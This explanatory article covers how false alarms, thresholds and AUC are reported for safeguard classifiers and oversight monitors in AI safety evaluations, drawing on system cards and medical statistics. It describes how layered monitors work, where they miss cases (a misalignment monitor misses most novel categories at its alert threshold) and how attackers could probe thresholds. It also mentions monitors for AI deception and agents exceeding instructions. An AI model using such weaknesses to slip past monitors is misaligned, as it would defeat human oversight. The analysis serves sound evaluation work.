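# AUC, thresholds and false alarms in dangerous-capability and safety evaluations of AI

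## What these evaluations test and how their errors are counted

Safety evaluations of artificial intelligence (AI) measure how much serious harm a system could cause and how well its developer can detect that harm as it develops. Most test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The harms include help with biological or chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, and damaging actions that a model takes without being instructed to. Developers run many of these tests themselves and publish the results in system cards, long documents released with new models.

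AI safety evaluations include two different kinds of measurement. A capability test examines whether a model as a whole can do a certain dangerous thing or help a person do it. A detector is any program that scores one case at a time and raises an alarm when the score is high enough. The case may be a user's request, the model's response, a whole conversation, or a run of an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps with software tools). A developer releases only a few models a year, and a capability test ends in a single judgement about each, so there are too few models to calculate a useful error rate. A detector on a popular product handles an enormous number of cases, so its mistakes can be expressed as rates.

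### Capability tests

A virology test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is typical. OpenAI gave the model 322 questions from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio about problems in laboratory experiments. Each question describes a laboratory situation and lists four to ten statements, and the model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. A group of 36 expert virologists had averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78%. The model passed the thresholds on three of four such tests, so OpenAI treats it as "High" in biology and chemistry. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for severe risks, this means the model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat and needs matching safeguards.

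OpenAI calls these marks "indicative thresholds". They are unrelated to a detector's threshold, which is a cut-off on the score of a single case.

Outside organisations take part in this work, though usually at the developer's invitation. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company ran most of the evaluations in-house, and external testers contributed to its risk judgements and decision to launch. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model could help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It released Fable 5.1 to the public with the same biological safeguards as the previous version. Developers can also limit access in response to a capability finding. Before the launch of Astra, OpenAI planned to open the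 model's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers first, and announced that it would work with government agencies and AI safety organisations to test those functions.

### Detectors

Many of the safeguards that follow from such findings are detectors that the developer runs continuously once the model is in use. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one example, in which smaller AI systems called classifiers check whether a user has asked Fable 5 for a restricted biology task and whether the model is producing harmful output. When a classifier fires, the system sends the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, and Opus 5 answers instead. Fable 5.2, a later version, works similarly. According to the product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications send flagged biology questions to Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity questions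 to the older Opus 4.8.

OpenAI arranges its detectors in layers. A fast classifier determines whether a message concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second, slower model determines which threat category the response belongs to, if any, and blocks responses in the high-risk categories. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's internal activity while it is writing. If one of these raises an alarm, the text on the user's screen pauses until a separate check blocks the answer or lets it continue. Another monitor follows whole agent runs, including the model's written reasoning, and can pause or end a conversation when it finds signs that the agent has exceeded its instructions. Inside the company, a similar monitor pages staff, who can stop the work.

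The consequences of a false alarm therefore vary a great deal. A mistaken flag from the fast classifier uses some computing time and perhaps causes a short delay, while one from the agent monitor may interrupt hours of work. The meaning of an error rate for a layered system depends on which layer's alarms it counts. OpenAI reports the combined performance of its misuse monitor's two layers, which is closer to what users experience than a figure for either layer alone.

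Developers also train models to refuse some requests themselves. A refusal looks much like a block to the user, but it normally involves no separate score and no threshold that the operator can adjust in small steps. OpenAI has trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary that OpenAI can switch on for riskier accounts, so there are only two settings.

### Thresholds and the four outcomes

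A detector raises an alarm when its score reaches a threshold that the operator chooses. Many classifiers give a score between 0 and 1, and the usual threshold is 0.5. *Evaluating artificial intelligence-enabled medical tests in cardiology* (Isaksen, Nørregaard and colleagues, 2025) shows that raising one such classifier's threshold to 0.97 produces fewer false detections but misses more true cases, while lowering it to 0.02 has the opposite effect. If the scores stay the same, reducing one kind of error by moving the threshold either increases the other kind or leaves it unchanged. This limit doesn't apply to retraining, which changes the scores. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it. In testing, about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model, and the classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research.

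Once the threshold is set, every case has one of four outcomes. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 requests, 10 of which are dangerous. At its threshold, it raises an alarm on 90% of the dangerous requests and 10% of the harmless ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | 9 (correct alarms) | 1 (missed case) | 10 |
| **Harmless** | 99 (false alarms) | 891 (correctly passed) | 990 |
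| **Total** | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Statisticians call this a confusion matrix and label the four outcomes true positives (9), false negatives (1), false positives (99) and true negatives (891). Isaksen and colleagues recommend that every study of a classifier print it. This is good advice because readers can calculate all the usual rates from the four counts, whatever names the study gives those rates.

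| Rate | Definition | Other names | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of all cases that are dangerous | base rate | 10 of 1,000 = 1% |
| Detection rate | share of dangerous cases that raise an alarm | true-positive rate, sensitivity, recall | 9 of 10 = 90% |
| False-positive rate | share of harmless cases that raise an alarm | one minus specificity | 99 of 990 = 10% |
| Precision | share of alarms that are correct | positive predictive value | 9 of 108 = about 8% |
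| False-alarm share | share of alarms that are false | one minus precision | 99 of 108 = about 92% |
| Flag rate | share of all cases that raise an alarm | – | 108 of 1,000 = 10.8% |

The detection rate and the false-positive rate together make up the detector's operating point. Eleven out of twelve alarms here are false, even though both rates look respectable, because harmless requests far outnumber dangerous ones. The detector flags 99 of the 990 harmless requests (10%) and 9 of the 10 dangerous ones (90%).

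Precision therefore changes with prevalence even when the detector stays the same. If 100 of the 1,000 requests were dangerous, the detector would raise 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones, a precision of 50%. Lendrem, Lendrem and colleagues (2019), in *Between a ROC and a hard place*, teach this case to clinicians as the "10-90-50 Rule", meaning that at a prevalence of 10%, half of the positive results from a test that is 90% sensitive and 90% specific are false. If 500 of the requests were dangerous, as in a test set with equal numbers of both kinds, precision would rise to 90%. A developer who relied on that figure would greatly overestimate the detector's precision in ordinary use, at a prevalence of 1%.

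Breast cancer screening shows the same effect in real data. The textbook chapter *Binary diagnostic tests* gives mammography results for 122,355 women, of whom 726 (0.6%) had cancer. Screening detected 629 of the cancers (87%) and gave false positives to 3,885 of the women without cancer (3.2%). Even so, only about 14% of the positive results were correct.

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector classifies correctly, is a poor guide when dangerous cases are rare. The detector in the example is 90% accurate, but a program that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate and catch no dangerous cases. Isaksen and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary blind cardiologist who screens the public for a heart rhythm disorder that affects 2% of people. The cardiologist picks 2% of the patients at random and is still 96.1% accurate.

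The term "false alarm rate" is also ambiguous. Clinical papers sometimes use it for what the table calls the false-alarm share. Lendrem and colleagues, for example, write that the false alarm rate depends critically on prevalence, directly after giving a false-positive rate of 10%, which does not depend on prevalence. Other fields, including signal detection, use the term for the false-positive rate. In the 1,000-request example it could therefore mean 92% or 10%, and readers can safely tell which only by checking the denominator. "Missed cases" is ambiguous in the same way. The one missed request is 10% of the dangerous requests but about 0.1% of the requests that raised no alarm.

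### What counts as a case, and as dangerous

The error counts also depend on the unit being counted. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) argue that the independent unit in a test must match whatever will be new when the classifier is used. In their example, 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people count as only 30 units if the claim is about new people. Similarly, a thousand messages from thirty conversations are much weaker evidence about new users than a thousand messages from separate users.

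The choice of unit, such as a message or a conversation, can change the error rate. If a detector has a false-positive rate of 1% per message and its errors are independent, about 18% of harmless 20-message conversations would set off at least one alarm (1 − 0.99²⁰). In practice the errors probably cluster, because a conversation about virology can set off the detector repeatedly, so the true figure would be lower than 18% but could still be many times 1%. Some dangers may also be visible only in a larger unit. OpenAI's threat model includes users who spread a harmful task across several sessions or accounts, with each step permissible on its own. A detector that scores single messages may miss this. For some API requests, OpenAI has no lasting conversation identifier, so its agent monitor cannot join them into a complete run.

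Evaluators must also decide which cases are dangerous before they can count errors, and the boundary is hard to draw in biology. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. The company's classifier is meant to flag such dual-use research, so an alarm on a pharmacologist's question counts as correct even if the pharmacologist intends no harm and loses access to the better model. "Dangerous" here means that the content falls under the developer's policy, so the share of flagged users who are malicious may be far smaller than the classifier's precision.

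Anthropic also blocks a safety margin of requests that are very likely benign. In its account of the biology safeguards, it counts alarms on very low-risk requests in that margin as false positives. In the system card for Fable 5.1, it defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", and a reader could take this to exclude alarms in a margin that the company widened on purpose. The same detector could have a different false-positive rate under each reading, so an evaluation needs to state its rule for labelling cases along with its results.

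### One figure for every threshold

All the rates above are measured at a single threshold. To describe a detector without choosing a threshold, researchers draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under this curve, the AUC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

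The curve does not depend on prevalence, so the detector in the example has the same AUC whether 8%, 50% or 90% of its alarms are correct. The AUC also covers thresholds that no operator would use, whereas a deployed detector runs at only one. For this reason, Isaksen and colleagues advise medical researchers not to report the AUC alone. Readers of an AI safety evaluation may not be able to learn from a single AUC figure how a detector performs at the threshold in use. They might learn this from the operating point, the precision at a realistic prevalence, or the plot of errors against prevalence that Lendrem and colleagues propose for clinical tests.

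## What published evaluation reports tell the reader

An AUC can hide false alarms only if developers publish one, and three OpenAI system cards from 2025 and 2026 describe detectors mainly with other statistics. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes precision and detection rates for several detectors, and the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes detection rates for a monitor that looks for misbehaviour by coding agents. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published refusal rates, pass rates and flag counts. OpenAI has issued more cards since then, and its *Deployment safety* page lists one devoted to a detector, a classifier for images of child sexual abuse.

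### The statistics in use

The table shows seven results from the three cards, with the details a reader would need to interpret them.

| Result | Source | Statistic | Test cases | Threshold | Dangerous share of test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology refusals | OpenAI, Astra | Safe responses: 99.8% (severe), 97.0% (dual-use); benign requests not refused: 97.8% | Synthetic, red-team and production prompts | None (trained behaviour) | Separate rate for each kind |
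| Command reviewer for agents | OpenAI, Astra | Detection rate and flag rate | 180 altered agent runs; 5,000 real requests | Not given | Separate test sets |
| Misalignment monitor | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Detection rate: 97.6% (clear cases), 69% (borderline) | 21 and 63 internal transcripts | Severity 3 on a scale of 0 to 4 | Dangerous and borderline cases only |
| Deception monitor | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Precision 81%, detection rate 84%; flag rate 2.1% | Internal dataset; production-like conversations | Not given | Not given |
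| Biology topic classifier | OpenAI, GPT-5 | F1 0.834, detection rate 96.0%, precision 73.7% | Biology and other conversations | Not given | Not given |
| Biology reasoning monitor | OpenAI, GPT-5 | F1 0.730, detection rate 83.8%, precision 64.7% | Earlier misses and borderline cases | Not given | Not given |
| Virology capability test | OpenAI, Astra | 55.78% of questions correct | 322 questions | 31%, based on experts | Does not apply |

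None of the seven results is an AUC. The main gap is that a reader often cannot work out the false-positive rate. For the three GPT-5 detectors, OpenAI gives precision but does not say how many of the test cases were dangerous. For the misalignment monitor, it names the threshold but reports no results on harmless transcripts.

Two of the rows include an F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate:

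F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

F1 does not show how a detector's errors divide between misses and false alarms, and neither does the AUC. Unlike the AUC, F1 applies to one threshold and changes with the share of dangerous cases in the test set, because precision does. Cases that the detector correctly passes do not enter the formula, so adding a million harmless requests, all handled correctly, would leave the score unchanged. OpenAI prints precision and detection rate next to F1, so a reader can ignore F1.

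OpenAI uses another combined figure, called g-mean², when it tests whether a monitor can infer a model's behaviour from its written reasoning. It is the detection rate multiplied by the share of harmless runs that the monitor passes. It does not depend on prevalence, but very different monitors can get the same score. A monitor that catches 99% of bad runs and passes 81% of harmless ones scores about 0.80, and so does one that catches 81% and passes 99%. On the same runs, the first monitor raises about 19 times as many false alarms. OpenAI also plots the two components separately, so readers can tell such monitors apart.

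The biology refusal results come closest to a full operating point. Unsafe responses to the most severe requests fell from 5.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, to 0.2% with Astra, while refusals of benign requests doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI describes this increase as slight, but readers can see both rates and judge the trade-off themselves. Astra's 99.8% rate of safe responses is not strictly a detection rate, because a general, harmless answer to a dangerous question also counts as safe. Outside testers from SecureBio found that 82.9% of the requests they wanted blocked were refused and 95.3% of benign ones were allowed.

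Other figures for the same model cover only one type of request. At Astra's stricter refusal boundary, the model scores 0.977 for safe responses in biology, but OpenAI gives no matching figure for benign requests. Readers would most want that missing figure, because a stricter boundary would probably increase refusals of benign requests.

The cybersecurity results are even harder to interpret as error rates. OpenAI scores each response from 0 (clearly disallowed) to 1 (safe and allowed), averages the scores within each source of test cases, and then averages across sources. Astra's 0.970 on production chats could mean that 3% of its responses scored 0 or that 6% scored 0.5. It could also reflect low scores on one source out of three.

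### Small test sets and flag rates

The misalignment monitor is a useful example because OpenAI states its threshold. The monitor rates the severity of each agent transcript from 0 to 4, and human reviewers mainly read those rated 3 or 4. Among 63 transcripts that staff had labelled as borderline severity 3, the monitor rated 69% at 3 or higher and 98.2% at 2 or higher. Lowering the threshold to 2 would therefore catch more borderline cases, but reviewers would have more transcripts to read. In a simulated deployment of Astra, 0.063% of tasks reached severity 3, while 13.62% were rated 1 or 2.

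The 97.6% detection rate on clear cases comes from only 21 transcripts. OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each, which makes 210 classifications, but repeated runs on one transcript are weak evidence of how the monitor would do on others. Baygin and colleagues describe the same problem with repeated recordings from the same patients. Even if the monitor had caught all 21 every time, its true miss rate on similar transcripts could be as high as about 13%, at 95% confidence.

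OpenAI also tested how the monitor might handle kinds of misbehaviour that its instructions didn't describe. For each labelled transcript, researchers removed the relevant category, or nearly all the detail about it, from the monitor's instructions and ran the monitor again. About 95% of the transcripts previously rated severity 3 still reached severity 2, but fewer than half reached severity 3, the threshold for sending a transcript to a human. The headline detection rate therefore applies to known categories, and the monitor would miss more than half of the transcripts in new categories at that threshold. This result is more informative than a more precise headline figure would be, and few evaluations of detectors include a similar test.

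OpenAI used separate test sets to measure misses and false alarms for the command reviewer, a second model that checks certain commands before an agent can run them. To measure the reviewer's detection rate on "dots", OpenAI's always-on agents, researchers edited real agent runs so that an action in each became disallowed, for example by deleting the user's permission. They made 30 cases in each of six categories. For false alarms, they replayed 5,000 unedited requests from employees' use of the agents and recorded how many the reviewer denied.

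The denial rate on real requests is a flag rate, and it limits the false-positive rate even if nobody labels the requests. Suppose the reviewer denied 100 of the 5,000 requests. If nearly all of them were harmless, the false-positive rate could not be much above 2%, even if every denial was a mistake. The detection rates by category are less certain. If the reviewer caught 27 of the 30 cases in one category, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 74% and 97%.

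A change in the flag rate is less informative than the rate itself. Anthropic's main published result for its retrained biology classifier is that about 85% fewer requests are sent to a weaker model. That could mean the share of biology requests sent there fell from 10% to 1.5% or from 0.1% to 0.015%, which would be very different for the affected researchers. The figure also does not separate false alarms from correct flags.

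### The misuse monitor

The structure of Astra's two-tier misuse monitor affects its error rates. The first tier, which identifies the topic, is a set of fast classifiers. Some read the model's internal activity, and others are updated versions of classifiers from earlier releases. If any of them flags the content, it goes to the second tier, a reasoning model that decides whether to block the response.

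A flag from any one classifier in the first tier is enough to send a conversation to the second, so adding a classifier can raise the first tier's detection and false-positive rates but never lower them. The system blocks only what both tiers flag, so it can't catch more than its weaker tier does. Using the GPT-5 figures, if the topic classifier sent 96.0% of dangerous conversations to the reasoning monitor, and the monitor caught 83.8% of those, the system would catch about 80%. This is a rough illustration, because OpenAI measured the two tiers on different tasks and test cases.

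The safeguards on ChatGPT Images 2.0, an image generator, combine in the opposite way. One model checks the prompt and another checks the finished image, and a violating image counts as caught if either one flags it. OpenAI reports the detection rate of each check, the images that only the prompt check catches, and the combined rate, so a reader can see whether the second check adds anything. A similar breakdown for the misuse monitor would show whether misses come from the topic classifiers or the reasoning model, which need different fixes.

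The false-positive rate of a two-tier system also depends on which harmless conversations the evaluator counts. Suppose that 2% of all harmless conversations concern biology or cybersecurity, and that the system blocks 5% of these. It blocks almost none of the rest, because the first tier lets through conversations about topics such as recipes and holiday plans. The false-positive rate is then 5% among harmless conversations on the two topics but only about 0.1% among all harmless conversations. Both figures are correct, but the first is more relevant to people who work in these fields, such as virologists.

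OpenAI's safeguards also vary by user. Its access programmes let vetted biology organisations and security specialists get some dual-use help that the monitor would otherwise block, and it applies stricter settings to accounts it considers risky. Anyone reporting a single pair of error rates for the monitor would have to specify which settings the rates apply to.

To test Astra's monitor, OpenAI assembled difficult cases from three sources:

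- borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from production traffic
- conversations that its investigations team wanted the system to catch
- synthetic examples of behaviour that the company had not seen in production

OpenAI employees and specialists in biology and cybersecurity checked the examples. OpenAI says the reasoning model performs comparably to GPT-5.5. The description of the test set does not include the number of cases from each source or the share that should trigger a block.

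This is a sensible way to find a monitor's weaknesses, because a random sample of traffic might contain almost no dangerous conversations, and the monitor would handle most of the harmless ones easily. But a reader can't easily tell from the results how the monitor behaves in ordinary use.

### Hard test sets and ordinary traffic

OpenAI warns readers about this difficulty elsewhere in the Astra card. The Production Benchmarks, one of its main safety evaluations, consist of conversations where its existing models did not yet respond ideally. OpenAI writes that error rates on them "are not representative of average production traffic", and repeats the warning for its simulated mental health conversations. The warning concerns the model's own responses, but the same reasoning applies to the misuse monitor's test set, which OpenAI also built from difficult cases.

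GPT-5.6 Sol's results show how much the choice of test cases can matter. The model responded safely 94.3% of the time on the severe prompts in the biology refusal evaluation, but it refused only 10.3% of the time on another set of severe biology prompts, which attacking models had written to get past earlier GPT models. Neither percentage is a general safety rate for the model.

It is especially hard to estimate precision on ordinary traffic from a difficult test set, because two effects bias the result in opposite directions. The test set usually has a much larger share of dangerous cases, which makes precision look too high. Its harmless cases are also unusually confusing, so the detector wrongly flags a larger share of them than it would of ordinary questions, which makes precision look too low. Without more information, a reader cannot tell which effect is larger.

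The GPT-5 reasoning monitor makes a good worked example. OpenAI tested it on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that an earlier version had missed, and on cases near the boundary between high-risk and low-risk biology. Its precision was 64.7% and its detection rate 83.8%. If *s* is the share of test cases that were dangerous, the false-positive rate follows from the definitions:

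false-positive rate = detection rate × (1 − precision) / precision × *s* / (1 − *s*)

The published figures are compatible with a false-positive rate of 46% if half the test cases are dangerous, 11% if a fifth are, and 5% if a tenth are. If OpenAI published the number of dangerous and harmless cases in the set, readers could calculate the actual rate.

Even that would not give the precision in ordinary use. Suppose half the test set was dangerous, but only 1,000 of a million real biology conversations are. At the same detection rate, the monitor would catch 838 of those 1,000. The number of false alarms would depend on how often it flags ordinary harmless conversations, which the test did not measure.

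| False-positive rate on ordinary conversations | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 46% (as on the hard cases) | about 457,000 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 46% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 89% |

The first row is unrealistic, since a monitor that blocked nearly half of all biology conversations would make the product useless for students. The other rows are plausible. OpenAI says it favoured a high detection rate over precision, so some safe uses would be blocked by accident, but it does not say how many.

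OpenAI's deception monitor checks a model's written reasoning for signs that its answer misrepresents what the model thought or did. On an internal dataset of deceptive and honest conversations, OpenAI estimated that the monitor had a precision of 81% and a detection rate of 84%. OpenAI also ran it on a large set of conversations representative of real use, where the monitor flagged about 2.1% of responses from GPT-5's reasoning model and 4.8% of those from o3, an older model.

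The published figures do not show that about four in five of the responses flagged in ordinary use were deceptive, though a reader might take the 81% precision to mean that. If half of the internal dataset was deceptive, the formula gives a false-positive rate of about 20%. At that rate, the monitor would have flagged roughly a fifth of honest responses in ordinary use, but it flagged only 2.1% of all responses. So either deceptive conversations made up at most about a tenth of the internal dataset, or its honest conversations were harder to classify than ordinary ones. In the second case, the false-positive rate does not carry over to ordinary use, and the precision may not either.

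A 2.1% flag rate alone doesn't show how many of the flags are correct. If the monitor still caught 84% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 0.5% of honest ones, about 77% of its flags would be correct. If it wrongly flagged 1.5%, only about 29% would be. The comparison between the two models is more reliable. If the monitor makes the same kinds of mistakes on both, the drop in flag rate from 4.8% to 2.1% reflects a real fall in deception, whatever the precision.

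The 81% figure has two further limits. OpenAI validated the monitor on conversations but reported flags per response, and a monitor's error rates can differ between the two. The figures also combine minor and serious kinds of deception. A monitor could be right about most of its flags and still be unreliable on serious deception if serious cases are a small share of the total.

Wrong labels can also distort a test. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on the hate category of the Production Benchmarks, down from 0.943 for the previous model. OpenAI found that the score came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policy allows such translations, so part of the apparent error rate came from wrong labels. Test sets full of borderline cases are particularly likely to have this problem, because people disagree about where the border lies.

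OpenAI sometimes estimates how often policy violations occur in ordinary traffic. For GPT-5.5, it regenerated the last response in a sample of recent conversations and estimated that 0.056% of turns would violate its harassment policy before other safeguards acted. With a comparable estimate for dangerous biology requests and the monitor's false-positive rate on the same traffic, readers could answer most of the questions that the test sets leave open.

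### What medical reporting rules require

Medical researchers have faced the same problem for decades, and their journals have developed checklists for reporting tests. STARD-AI, which Sounderajah and colleagues published in 2025, extends a checklist for diagnostic accuracy studies to cover AI. Researchers who follow the original checklist report the cut-off for a positive result, whether they chose it in advance, and a table of test results against true diagnoses. Isaksen and colleagues recommend the same table, called a confusion matrix, for cardiology.

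TRIPOD+AI, by Collins and colleagues (2024), covers models that predict a patient's diagnosis or future health. If such a model sorts patients into classes, researchers must explain how they chose the thresholds. They must also specify how they measured the model's performance, including how well it ranks patients and how closely its predicted risks match observed ones. The AUC measures only the ranking. Isaksen and colleagues likewise advise against reporting only the area under the curve in medical studies.

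By these rules, the GPT-5 reasoning monitor's results would be incomplete. They include a detection rate and precision, which many readers would want first, but no cut-off or counts. The biology refusal results cover false alarms better but omit the number of prompts, so a reader cannot judge how certain the 99.8% is. OpenAI reports its tests of jailbreak resistance more fully. For the severe biology prompts mentioned above, it gives Astra's refusal rate as 98.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 96.8% to 99.5%.

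AI safety has its own reporting standard, STREAM (McCaslin et al., 2025), but it covers capability tests, specifically the chemical and biological evaluations in developers' model reports. Developers who follow it explain how they built a test, how they tried to bring out the model's best performance, and how human experts did on the same questions. OpenAI's account of the virology test covers much of this, including the number of questions, who wrote them, the scoring rule and the experts' scores. A developer could follow STREAM fully and still report very little about the detectors that protect the released model.

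The Swedish mammography trial that Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026 is an example of stronger evidence. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI support. Radiologists using the AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, without raising more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

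The trial measured the whole procedure, including the software, its settings and the radiologists who acted on its output, in the population that the programme screens. Prevalence and the difficulty of the cases were therefore realistic without adjustment. Follow-up between screenings also revealed cancers that both the software and the radiologists had missed. A reader can judge the benefit without knowing the score at which the software marks an image as suspicious.

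An AI developer could test two versions of a detector on live traffic, using each for a different group of users, and compare how many harmless requests each one blocks. OpenAI already compares models in a similar way. In early tests that gave some users GPT-5 and others the previous model, sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, was 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

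Missed cases would be much harder to count. A tumour that screening misses usually causes symptoms eventually, and a doctor then records it, but a person who gets dangerous help from a chatbot has good reason to hide it. A developer can look for missed cases by reviewing a random sample of conversations that raised no alarm, but if only a few in a million are dangerous, the sample would have to be enormous. Developers will therefore still need test sets of difficult dangerous cases to measure the detection rate, even if they measure false alarms on live traffic.

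### The case for withholding thresholds

Developers have a serious reason not to publish everything about a detector. OpenAI describes the safeguards part of the Astra card as a public summary of an internal report that includes details unsuitable for disclosure, such as information that attackers might find useful. OpenAI does not mention thresholds specifically, but they would be an obvious example. An attacker who knew the threshold and could see or estimate a request's score could keep rewording the request until it scored just below the threshold.

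Attackers can already learn something about the detector's settings by trial and error, since they can see when the system blocks a response. But OpenAI may send accounts that repeatedly trigger its monitors for closer review, and may then restrict or ban them. If the settings are secret, attackers have to make more attempts, which makes them more likely to be caught. This is a good argument for keeping the numerical cut-off itself secret.

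The risk of helping attackers is a much weaker argument for withholding the operating point. A cut-off of 0.97 would not help readers judge the detector if they cannot see the scores. The detection rate and false-positive rate at that cut-off would help, and they do not reveal how to word a request so that it scores lower. An attacker could learn something from them about the odds of success, but OpenAI has already accepted that risk by publishing a detection rate for the GPT-5 reasoning monitor, which implies that about one in six of the difficult dangerous cases got through.

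Results for separate categories are more sensitive, because they could show an attacker the category where detection is weakest. A developer might reasonably publish an overall detection rate and keep the breakdown for specific pathogens or attack methods private. The false-positive rate needs less protection, because it mainly describes what happens to legitimate users. Breaking it down by field would help a hospital or university decide whether the product suits its staff.

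A general description of a threshold is a poor substitute for error rates. OpenAI says that it set the thresholds of Astra's external misalignment monitor "to be conservative", but warns that the monitor may still miss misaligned behaviour. Here, "conservative" probably means that the monitor raises alarms readily, though in other settings it can mean raising fewer alarms to avoid false accusations. Under either meaning, readers can't tell from this description how many harmless agent runs the monitor interrupts.

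A developer can keep the cut-off secret and still publish the following:

- the four outcome counts at the threshold in use, for each test set
- the sources of the test cases, the number from each, and the rule for labelling them
- the unit that each count refers to, such as a message, a conversation or an agent run
- the flag rate on a sample of ordinary traffic, with the precision that reviewers found among those flags
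- whether the developer fixed the threshold before the test and whether it has changed since

Outside testers can check some of what remains private. During Astra's testing, four private companies received feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked their attempts, information that ordinary users do not get. OpenAI also shared its confidential biological threat scenarios with selected third parties. Under similar terms, an evaluator could run a detector at its real threshold on an independent set of cases and publish the error rates without revealing the threshold. Publication alone would still leave the developer to choose the test cases, label them and report the score, and independent testing would avoid that problem.

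## What the area under the curve measures and when it is the right figure

Those system cards don't give AUCs for detectors, but researchers who develop new detectors often do. Anthropic, for example, reported AUCs above 99% for simple detectors that read a model's internal activity. A high AUC means a detector usually ranks dangerous cases above harmless ones. The detector can still miss most dangerous cases at a false-positive rate low enough for practical use, because the AUC averages the share of dangerous cases caught over all false-positive rates, and low rates make up very little of that range.

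### An average over all false-positive rates

Suppose a detector gives two dangerous requests scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and five harmless ones scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each dangerous request with each harmless one gives ten pairs. The dangerous request has the higher score in nine of them, so the AUC is 0.9. A tie would count as half a correct pair.

The same number is also an average of detection rates. If the operator sets the threshold at 0.7, the score of the highest harmless request, the detector catches one of the two dangerous requests (50%). If the operator lowers it to the score of each of the other four harmless requests in turn, the detector catches both every time (100%). The average of the five detection rates is 90%. Over these five thresholds, the false-positive rate rises in equal steps from 20% to 100%.

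This works for any detector. Pick a harmless case at random and call its score *s*. The chance that a random dangerous case scores higher than *s* is the detection rate at a threshold of *s*. The false-positive rate at that threshold is the share of harmless cases that score at least *s*. A random harmless case is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of harmless cases, so this false-positive rate is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Averaging over all harmless cases gives

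AUC = P(dangerous score > harmless score) = ∫₀¹ D(t) dt

where D(t) is the detection rate at a false-positive rate of t. Carrington, Fieguth and colleagues (2020), in *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data*, add a third reading: the AUC is also the average share of harmless cases that the detector passes, taken over all detection rates.

The AUC is the average true-positive rate across all false-positive rates, each weighted equally. The range below 1% is a hundredth of the horizontal axis, so it can add at most 0.01 to the AUC, while the range above 50% can add 0.5. A detector that caught nothing at false-positive rates below 1% and everything above that would have an AUC of 0.99.

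It is possible to calculate what an AUC does guarantee at a particular false-positive rate *f*. The ROC curve never falls as the false-positive rate rises, so the detection rate is at most D(f) to the left of *f*, and it is at most 1 to the right. The AUC therefore cannot exceed f × D(f) + (1 − f), which rearranges to

D(f) ≥ 1 − (1 − AUC) / f

An AUC of 0.99 guarantees a detection rate of at least 80% at a false-positive rate of 5%, but guarantees nothing at 1%. A detector would need an AUC of 0.999 to guarantee 90% detection at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 0.9999 to guarantee it at 0.1%. Most real detectors do better than these minimums, but a reader can't tell from the AUC how much better.

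The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often recommend more extensive surgery when the probability is at least 10%. If a programming error divided every estimate by 100, no patient would reach that threshold, but the AUC would still be 0.91. Similarly, retraining a detector could lower all its scores without changing its AUC, and the old threshold would then miss many more dangerous cases.

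### Three detectors with the same AUC

Statisticians often study ROC curves by assuming that the scores of each group follow a normal distribution. The curve then depends on two numbers:

a = (mean dangerous score − mean harmless score) / standard deviation of dangerous scores

b = standard deviation of harmless scores / standard deviation of dangerous scores

Colak, Mutlu and colleagues (2012) give the resulting formulas in *Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests*:

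detection rate = Φ(a + b × Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate))

AUC = Φ(a / √(1 + b²))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 because 1% of the distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. To get a false-positive rate of 1%, an operator has to set the threshold above the mean of the harmless scores by 2.33 of their standard deviations. The detection rate is the share of dangerous scores above that threshold. The AUC formula comes from subtracting a random harmless score from a random dangerous one. The difference is also normally distributed, and the AUC is the chance that it is positive.

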